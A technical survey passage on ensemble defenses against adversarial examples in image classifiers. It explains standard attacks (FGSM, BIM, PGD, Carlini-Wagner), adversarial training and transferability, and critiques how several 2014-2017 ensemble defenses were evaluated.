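# Ensemble defenses against adversarial examples and the attacks that broke them

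## Adversarial examples, ensembles and the standard attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The classifier here is nearly always a neural network that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, its members, into one prediction. Ensembles tend to be more accurate than single networks on ordinary images, because members that err on different images outvote each other's mistakes. From 2017 many researchers hoped for a similar gain against adversarial examples, since the same change would have to fool all or most of the members. But *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had already listed model averaging among the techniques that do not make a network much less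 vulnerable.

Let $x$ be an image with true label $y$, and let $C(x)$ be the class the network predicts. A changed image $x'$ is an adversarial example if $C(x') \neq y$ and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a specific wrong class $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand.

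Four collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST: small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size, in 100 classes.
- ImageNet: larger photographs, in 1,000 classes.

A defense that works on MNIST may well fail on the others, because MNIST is by far the easiest of the four.

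### Measuring the change

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, so to the network it is a list of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any one of those numbers. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

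If the ℓ∞ budget is 8 levels out of 255, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change all 3,072 values by up to 8 levels at once. Most papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so the budget becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

An ℓ2 budget instead limits the length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few values. With a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker could move a single value by about 127 levels and leave the rest unchanged, or move every value by a little over 2 levels. A change of 8 levels in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget, so robustness figures under the two norms are not comparable.

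*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defenses, fixed the budgets at 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for both CIFAR collections and at 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. A common ℓ∞ budget on MNIST is much larger, at 0.3, but the digits stay mostly legible because nearly all their pixels are black or white. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

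Real attackers have no particular reason to stay within such limits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this way of modelling the attacker is highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation for why such small changes matter, starting from a linear model, whose score for a class is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the pixel values. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If the attacker sets every $\eta_i$ to $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average absolute value of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the rise is about $96m$. Goodfellow and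 colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

The argument also applies to ensembles, because an average of linear scores is itself linear. Averaging therefore helps only to the extent that the members' weights differ and cancel out.

### Logits, softmax and the loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits of $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to 1, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class:

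$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is the right one, the loss is 0.41. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Both use gradients computed by backpropagation to choose the direction of the adjustment.

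Cross-entropy is sensitive to the scale of the logits. Multiplying the logits in the example by ten doesn't change the network's decisions, but it raises the first probability to 0.99995 and almost eliminates the gradient of the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model on which the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. The usual attack failed until they divided the logits by a constant. Researchers call this gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients don't help an attacker find them.

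### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear argument directly. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, this single step made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images. They designed it to be fast to compute rather than strong.

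The basic iterative method (BIM) comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. It takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\big)\big\}.$$

The clipping resets any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ or is outside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one level per step, and their rule gives 10 steps when $\varepsilon$ is 8 levels.

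Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is nearly the same procedure. The difference is that it begins at a random point within the budget. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write it in a form that covers any norm:

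$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B(x_k + \alpha g), \qquad g = \arg\max_{\|v\|_p \le 1} v^\top \nabla_x L(x_k,y).$$

Here $B$ is the set of images within the budget, $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves a point outside $B$ to the nearest point inside it, and $g$ is the steepest direction under the chosen norm. For ℓ∞ that direction is the sign of the gradient, and for ℓ2 it is the gradient divided by its length. The random start lets an attacker run PGD many times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. But they tested one loss function on particular networks, so the conjecture may not hold when a defense alters the network.

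An iterated attack should beat a single-step one because it can adjust its direction when the loss is nonlinear. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with the method described below, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. If a single-step attack beats an iterated one, Carlini and colleagues say, the iterated attack is most likely not working properly.

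The fourth attack turns the problem around. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class $t$, instead of the greatest loss within a fixed budget. Their ℓ2 version solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big),$$

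subject to $x+\delta$ being a valid image. The function $f$ is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the target. It stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$, so with $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops pushing as soon as the target draws level with its strongest rival, while a larger $\kappa$ forces a confident mistake. Confident mistakes are more likely to transfer, which means to fool a second network as well. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and the attacker finds it by binary search. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write $x+\delta$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimize over $w$.

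They chose $f$ by testing seven candidate functions. The best needed changes to the input about a third as large as the worst did. Because $f$ uses logits, a saturated softmax does not shrink its gradient toward zero, as it does with cross-entropy. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded against it every time.

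### Adversarial training

The most durable defense of the period puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

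The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples instead of the original images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 levels each within a budget of 8 levels.

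Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples. A network trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces, but had no resistance to PGD.

Adversarial training needs several extra gradient computations per update, and it lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of them correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after normal training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked adversarial training and eight other recent defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, but found nothing that invalidated the original claims for adversarial training. Any ensemble with adversarially trained members therefore starts with some robustness that does not come from combining models, and a fair test has to separate that robustness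 from whatever the ensemble adds.

### What the attacker knows, and what robust accuracy measures

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and the defense. A black-box attacker may see the output probabilities for images they choose, only the predicted class, or nothing at all. Without any access, the attacker has to build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. The defender may keep fresh random choices secret, like a cryptographic key, but should assume the attacker knows how the system makes them.

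Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is designed without regard to the defense, while an adaptive attack is designed specifically to defeat it. A static attack on an ensemble might use adversarial examples made against one ordinary network, whereas an adaptive attack would compute gradients through all the members and the rule that combines them. Only adaptive attacks provide much evidence about security. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of new defenses that their inventors tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, although many of those attacks were too weak to show whether the defense worked.

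Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, it would be the share for which no allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify, but computing that exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Every measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might succeed on images where the tested attack failed.

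Croce and Hein showed how loose the bound can be. Their AutoAttack package combines two improved versions of PGD, an attack that minimizes the size of the change, and a black-box attack that uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. For the public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack fell modestly, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy loss and 0% under PGD with a loss built from differences between logits.

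AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran it on 1,024 images per model. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. Standard attacks are much less reliable against classifiers that make random choices when they classify, as several ensembles do, so RobustBench, which relies on AutoAttack, does not admit such classifiers.

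### Ways to combine members

Let an ensemble have $M$ members, and write $z^{(m)}(x)$ for the logits of member $m$. The two commonest rules average either the probabilities or the logits and pick the class with the highest average:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\big(z^{(m)}(x)\big), \qquad \bar z(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}(x).$$

Under majority vote, each member names its top class and the class with the most votes wins.

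Majority voting, averaging probabilities and averaging logits can give different answers. Suppose three members classify an image as cat or dog, and the cat logit is ahead by 2 in two of them and behind by 10 in the third. The majority vote is cat, and so is the averaged prediction, with a probability of 0.59. The average logit favors dog, because logits are unbounded and one member can outweigh the other two. If the two leads shrink from 2 to 1, the vote is still cat, but the average probability of cat drops to 0.49, which also favors dog. An attacker who can change one member's logits by a large amount may therefore change an averaged prediction without changing the majority vote.

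With either kind of averaging, a white-box attacker can treat the ensemble as one large network and run PGD on its averaged output. The only added difficulty is that each step takes $M$ times as much computation. Voting is harder to attack with gradients because the vote count stays constant under small changes to the image and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can instead follow the gradient of the averaged probabilities and check the vote at the end.

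The last option is to refuse an answer when the members disagree. The attacker then has to make all the members predict the same wrong class, which is harder than making them misclassify the image in different ways. But the attacker can optimize for this directly by summing one Carlini-Wagner loss term per member, all with the same target class. Requiring unanimity also rejects some unperturbed images, 15% of them if three members are each right 95% of the time and make their errors on different images. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers who propose such defenses to report how accuracy on unperturbed images falls as the rejection rule gets stricter.

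## Averaging independently trained networks, 2014 to 2017

The simplest ensemble defense is to train several ordinary networks and average their predictions. The case for it rests on an argument about probability that is older than adversarial examples. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, proposed combining similar networks to reduce their errors on new data, and Thomas Dietterich's *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (2000) has a standard version of the reasoning. Suppose that each of $M$ classifiers errs with probability $p$, and that they err independently. With $M$ odd, a majority errs with probability

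$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{M-k}.$$

For eleven members that are each wrong 30% of the time, the sum is 0.078. For 21 such members it is below 0.03.

The same reasoning suggests a defense if "wrong" is replaced by "fooled". If an attack fools each of eleven members on a different random 30% of images, it should fool the majority on only about 8%. This benefit depends on both the low rate and the independence of the failures. If the attack fools each member on 60% of images, still independently, it fools the majority on 75%, so voting makes things worse. If it fools every member on the same 30% of images, it fools the majority on that 30% too, however many members there are.

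The independence condition fails against an attacker who has seen every member, because it describes errors on images chosen without regard to the members. The attacker searches the whole region within the budget for a single point where most members fail. How often the members fail at typical points is very weak evidence of whether such a point exists. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced adversarial examples, had already found this gap between typical and chosen points in single networks. Random noise left its small MNIST networks with error rates of 2% to 3%, about the same as on clean images, while chosen changes of the same size fooled the networks on every image.

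A linear calculation gives a sense of how much averaging could help. Take $M$ linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1, and an image at ℓ2 distance $d$ from each one's decision boundary, the surface where its prediction changes. If every pair of weight vectors has cosine similarity $\rho$, the smallest change that flips the averaged prediction has length

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}}.$$

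With unrelated weights ($\rho = 0$) this is $d\sqrt{M}$, so fooling an ensemble of eleven members takes a change 3.3 times as large as fooling one network. If the weights are somewhat alike, the gain levels off at $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, which is a factor of 2 for $\rho = 0.25$. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide.

### Two tests from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the hypothesis that individual models have quirks that averaging removes. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST. (A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input.) Each network had its own random seed, which determined its initial weights, the order of its training images and the units that dropout switched off during training.

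With a budget of 0.25, adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble produced an error rate of 91.1%, slightly higher than the 89.4% for a single maxout network. Examples made against just one of the twelve members still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. This last result is stronger evidence against the independence argument, because the other eleven networks had played no part in making those examples and would have outvoted the twelfth if they had failed on different images.

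Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran a related test with "fooling images". An evolutionary algorithm makes these by mutating images at random and keeping whichever one scores highest for each class, until a network is confident that some meaningless pattern is, say, a starfish. The algorithm uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients. Fooling images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they don't start from a correctly classified photograph.

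For the ensemble test, they averaged the scores of three ImageNet networks, CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, the algorithm had found images for 231 of the 1,000 classes that the ensemble assigned to the intended class with at least 90% confidence. The median confidence over all classes was 65.2%. Against a single network, the median had reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, so averaging made the search harder. But 65.2% is slightly above the single network's median confidence on real photographs (60.3%). CaffeNet and AlexNet also have nearly the same architecture, so the ensemble was less varied than one with three distinct architectures.

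In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against GoogLeNet alone, and AlexNet gave only 20.7% of them the same label. Most fooling images made for one architecture therefore did not transfer to the other, but a search that used the averaged score still found many that fooled the averaged networks.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

The twelve-network result needs an explanation, because nothing in the attack forced the other eleven networks to fail. Szegedy and colleagues were the first to report that adversarial examples transfer between networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained two small networks on one half and a third network on the other. For each network, they then computed the smallest changes they could find to the test images that fooled it. The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged about 0.06 on a scale of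 0 to 1.

These minimal examples fooled the other networks only 5% to 26% of the time. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, the rates rose to between 22% and 98%, while random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3% of images. The highest rates, 96% and 98%, were between the two networks trained on the same half of the data. A minimal adversarial example lies just past one network's boundary, so it doesn't fool a second network whose boundary is slightly further out, but a slightly larger change does. Testing transfer with minimal examples therefore makes networks seem more different than they are.

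Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this leaves transfer unexplained, since two networks would then share an adversarial example only by luck. In their linear account, a perturbation $\eta$ in any direction that has a positive dot product with the loss gradient raises a network's loss, and it fools the network if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Many directions meet this condition, so adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of tiny pockets. A perturbation made for one network also fools a second if its dot product with the second network's gradient is large enough.

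That still requires the two gradients to be similar. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained with the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. Because learning algorithms generalize, this classifier has roughly the same weights whichever part of the data it is trained on. The networks would then have roughly the same weaknesses.

To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models: softmax regression, which is linear up to the final softmax, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is highly nonlinear and responds to an image's closeness to stored templates. If a shared linear component causes transfer, softmax regression should assign the examples to the same wrong classes as the maxout network. On images where both models erred, softmax regression predicted the maxout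 network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would match 11% of the time.

The gap between the two models is in the predicted direction, but 54.3% is high for a model meant to be the nonlinear contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues took the high figure to mean that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. They claimed only that linear behavior explains a significant share of transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) supports this claim with an experiment that trained pairs of small MNIST networks to have either parallel or perpendicular input gradients. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

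ImageNet networks fit the linear account less well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five of them and found that their gradients at the same image were almost orthogonal. If the linear account held, adversarial examples should barely transfer between such networks. But strong adversarial examples built on one network often fooled the others, which classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly.

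To find the reason, Liu and colleagues plotted the networks' decision boundaries around one image, in a plane containing one network's gradient direction and a random direction. The boundaries of all five networks lined up closely, and all were nearer to the image along that gradient than along the random direction. So large networks may have very different gradients at an image and still have boundaries in nearly the same places. One image is weak evidence for that, but Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the same thing over the MNIST test set. Along the adversarial direction, their first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in ℓ2 distance, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first, so an attacker who moves the image about a fifth farther than needed to fool the first network will typically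 fool both.

They also found, on average, 44 mutually orthogonal perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 5 that fooled a fully connected MNIST network, and 25 of these also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type used in most of the ensembles discussed here, the averages were only 15 and 2. On a specially modified version of MNIST, adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model at all. Transfer is therefore common but not inevitable, so later defenses could try to train ensemble members that do not share weaknesses.

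*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to patterns in the training data. Researchers perturbed CIFAR-10 training images until a network assigned them to a chosen wrong class, and then relabelled them with that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong. But a new network trained only on these images classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The tiny perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help predict the class, and networks trained separately on the same kind of data will tend to learn the same patterns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that these patterns are of little use to models trained in other ways, such as diffusion models, and called them shortcuts of one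 training paradigm. Under either account, the members of an ensemble should share weaknesses if they are all classifiers trained on the same labelled images.

### Attacks on mixed ensembles in 2016

Mixing architectures is one way to make ensemble members less alike. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, went further with an MNIST ensemble that took a majority vote among five types of model: a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbor classifier.

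The researchers had no method for attacking the vote itself, so they tested the ensemble on adversarial examples made for its individual models. Its worst result was on examples made for logistic regression, 44.14% of which it misclassified. The support vector machine misclassified 91% of these examples and the decision tree 87%, so these two and logistic regression could form a wrong majority. The neural network, the ensemble's best member, would have done better alone on these examples, since it misclassified at most 38.27% of the examples made for any of the five models.

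Liu and colleagues did attack an ensemble directly, but their goal was to make adversarial examples that would transfer to an unknown network, not to evaluate a defense. They guessed that an example that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another. They averaged the softmax outputs of four of their five ImageNet networks, ran 100 steps of the Adam optimizer against the average, and tested the resulting examples on all five. They did this five times, leaving out a different network each time, on 100 images that all five networks had classified correctly.

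In every run, accuracy fell to 0% on all four attacked networks and to between 0% and 6% on the network left out. This is the white-box attack on an averaging ensemble, and it succeeded completely even though the members had two or three different architectures. However, the changes were large, with a root mean square of about 17 levels out of 255, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels allows a root mean square of at most 8. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the attack would work with a small budget. Liu and colleagues found that changes of less than 2 levels were enough to fool any one of the networks. If the linear calculation above held for these networks, fooling four with orthogonal gradients would take only about twice that.

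Single-step attacks on the same averages sometimes failed. Liu and colleagues suggested that the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to each member's when the members' gradients are orthogonal to each other. That seems overstated for four networks, because four orthogonal vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.5 with their average. But a single-step attack has to follow one compromise direction, which a 100-step attack can correct as it proceeds.

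### Ten networks against FGSM and BIM

Ten months later, in September 2017, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) first released *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, which returned to ensembles as a defense in their own right. They worked at ETAS, a Bosch subsidiary, and were thinking of the cameras in self-driving cars. They described their paper as the first to consider ensembles as the sole defense, although Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested an ensemble of twelve networks with no other defense. Ensembles were attractive because they raise accuracy on unperturbed images, while most defenses lower it.

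Each ensemble had ten small convolutional networks and predicted the class with the highest average probability. Strauss and colleagues tried four ways of making the members differ:

- Random initialization: the same architecture and data, with different starting weights.
- Mixed models: slightly different architectures, for example with an extra layer or extra filters.
- Bagging: each member trains on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the distinct images.
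- Gaussian noise: each member trains on images with a little random noise added.

The white-box attacks followed either the loss gradient of one of the ten networks or the average of all ten gradients. Each was run with both FGSM and BIM. On MNIST, the FGSM budget was 0.3 and the BIM budget was 0.2, with 8 steps of 0.025. On CIFAR-10, the budgets and step size were one tenth as large.

The tables give accuracy in percent. "Alone" is a single network attacked with its own gradient, "one" is the ensemble attacked with one member's gradient, and "all" is the ensemble attacked with the average of all ten members' gradients.

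**MNIST**

| Members differ by | Clean, alone | Clean, ensemble | FGSM, alone | FGSM, one | FGSM, all | BIM, alone | BIM, one | BIM, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 99.1 | 99.4 | 37.9 | 61.0 | 45.2 | 9.1 | 65.2 | 88.8 |
| Mixed models | 99.2 | 99.4 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 46.1 | 5.8 | 66.6 | 90.8 |
| Bagging | 99.0 | 99.3 | 40.5 | 67.4 | 57.2 | 11.1 | 70.7 | 92.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 99.0 | 99.2 | 55.9 | 78.2 | 70.4 | 54.3 | 91.5 | 97.7 |

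**CIFAR-10**

| Members differ by | Clean, alone | Clean, ensemble | FGSM, alone | FGSM, one | FGSM, all | BIM, alone | BIM, one | BIM, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 79.8 | 84.5 | 17.8 | 45.4 | 33.0 | 11.9 | 52.3 | 68.3 |
| Mixed models | 79.0 | 84.0 | 16.4 | 43.4 | 31.4 | 11.4 | 52.6 | 67.7 |
| Bagging | 78.2 | 84.2 | 18.2 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 12.8 | 56.2 | 71.7 |
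| Gaussian noise | 71.6 | 76.9 | 29.7 | 61.0 | 47.1 | 30.8 | 67.4 | 72.8 |

This result looks strong. BIM cut a single CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 11.9%, but left the randomly initialized ensemble at 52.3% or 68.3%. Adding noise to the training images gave the best accuracy under attack, partly because it made each member more robust by itself, but it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about 8 percentage points.

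The last two columns show a problem with the BIM attack. Averaging all ten gradients made it weaker than using one member's gradient in all eight rows, whereas averaging made FGSM stronger in all eight, as expected. Under BIM, the randomly initialized CIFAR-10 ensemble kept 52.3% accuracy against an attacker who used one member and 68.3% against an attacker who used all ten. An attacker who knows all ten members can still choose to use only one, so the extra knowledge can't make the best available attack weaker. The 68.3% therefore reflects a failed search for adversarial examples, and the ensemble's true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 52.3%.

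Strauss and colleagues noticed the reversal and called it surprising. They suggested that the gradients of different members may point toward different local maxima of the loss and "block each other" in later iterations. This is plausible, and the step size would have made it worse. Eight steps of 0.0025 add up to exactly 0.02, so a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if all eight steps go the same way. A single reversed step leaves it at 0.015. If the signs were completely random, the average displacement would be about 0.0055, roughly a quarter of the budget. The PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training had more slack, because its steps added up to 1.75 times the budget. In their 2020 work on adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues suspected a similar problem in the evaluation of another ensemble, where the attack took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each.

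There is also a mismatch between the averaged gradient and the ensemble it was meant to attack. The ensemble averages probabilities. If $p^{(m)}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to the true class, and $L_m = -\log p^{(m)}$ is its loss, the gradient of the ensemble's own loss is

$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p^{(m)}\Big) = \frac{\sum_m p^{(m)}\,\nabla_x L_m}{\sum_m p^{(m)}}.$$

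The correct gradient therefore weights each member's gradient by the probability that member still assigns to the true class, so a member that is already thoroughly fooled contributes almost nothing. Strauss and colleagues weighted all ten members equally, so fooled members continued to influence the attack's direction, while members that were still correct with high confidence had small gradients and little influence. This hardly matters at the first step, when most members are still correct, which may be why FGSM was not weakened.

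Two later papers on attacking ensembles describe related problems. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) points out that when an attacker follows the gradient of an averaged classifier, members that already misclassify the image still contribute to it and can steer the search away from promising regions. *TREND* (2020) reports a case where one member almost entirely determined the averaged gradient. Scaling the gradients to give each member equal influence before averaging made the attack up to 1.56 times as successful, without requiring more computation.

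The FGSM and BIM columns can't safely be compared with each other, because the FGSM budget was 1.5 times the BIM budget. With all ten gradients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33.0% under FGSM, the single-step attack, and 68.3% under BIM, the iterated one. A stronger result from the single-step attack would normally suggest gradient masking, but some of the difference may come from its larger budget.

Most of the ensembles' apparent robustness came from the BIM results. Against FGSM using all ten gradients, the randomly initialized ensemble gained only 7 percentage points over a single network on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. These gains are larger than Goodfellow and colleagues had found, but they are compatible with their conclusion that ensembles offer limited resistance.

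Strauss and colleagues also compared bagging with adversarial training and defensive distillation, and reported that bagging was better than both on every measure. On CIFAR-10 under BIM, bagging kept 71.7% accuracy, against 31.1% for adversarial training and 36.4% for distillation. They attacked the ensemble only with the averaged gradient in this comparison. The bagged ensemble had kept 56.2% when attacked with one member's gradient, which is a smaller lead over the other two defenses.

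The adversarially trained baseline looks weak, though. It was a single network trained on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, a method Goodfellow and colleagues had used to cut a maxout network's error rate under FGSM to 17.9% on MNIST. In the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, the adversarially trained network had 35.9% accuracy under FGSM on MNIST and 17.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.9% and 17.8% for the undefended networks. Adversarial training gave no protection against the attack used in training, which suggests that something was wrong with the baseline. Bagging combined with adversarial training did better under FGSM than bagging alone, with 50.1% accuracy against 35.7% on CIFAR-10, and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on clean images.

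Strauss and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only simple attacks, but expected ensembles to help against others too. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that standard PGD reduced accuracy to nearly zero on randomized ensembles whose members shared an architecture but had different random weights, even though each gradient came from a changing mix of members. The paper attributes this to the shared architecture, which let PGD find adversarial examples that worked on every member.

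## Specialist networks and combined detectors, 2017

Networks trained on the same labelled images share many weaknesses, so in 2017 several groups built ensembles whose members differed by design rather than by chance. Some gave each member a different set of classes to learn, while others combined defenses meant for different kinds of perturbation. Most of these systems could also reject an input instead of classifying it. The groups hoped that an attacker who confused an ensemble would still be unable to make its members agree on the same wrong answer.

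### The specialists+1 ensemble

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples Through an Ensemble of Specialists*, started from an observation about FGSM. They attacked 500 training images of each class and tabulated the resulting mistakes in a confusion matrix. Images of any one class mostly ended up in just a few other classes. They used this matrix to decide what each member should learn:

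1. For each class $i$, rank the other classes by how often FGSM examples of class $i$ end up in them. Starting from the top, add classes to a subset $U_i$ until it covers at least 80% of the mistakes.
2. Put the remaining classes, including $i$ itself, into a second subset $U_{i+K}$, where $K$ is the number of classes.
3. Train one specialist network on each subset, using only images of its classes, and one generalist on all the classes.

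With $K$ classes, this gives $2K+1$ networks, which for ten classes means 20 specialists and a generalist. Each class $k$ belongs to exactly one subset in each pair, so $K$ specialists and the generalist are trained on it, and it can get at most $K+1$ votes.

To classify an image, every network votes for its top class. If a class gets all $K+1$ of its possible votes, the ensemble averages the probabilities from only the networks that voted for it. Otherwise, it averages the probabilities from all $2K+1$ networks. It rejects the image if the highest average probability is below a threshold.

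Suppose there are three classes, and FGSM turns cats mostly into dogs, dogs mostly into cats, and ships into cats and dogs equally often. The subsets are then:

| Class | Frequent mistakes | Remaining classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | {dog} | {cat, ship} |
| Dog | {cat} | {dog, ship} |
| Ship | {cat, dog} | {ship} |

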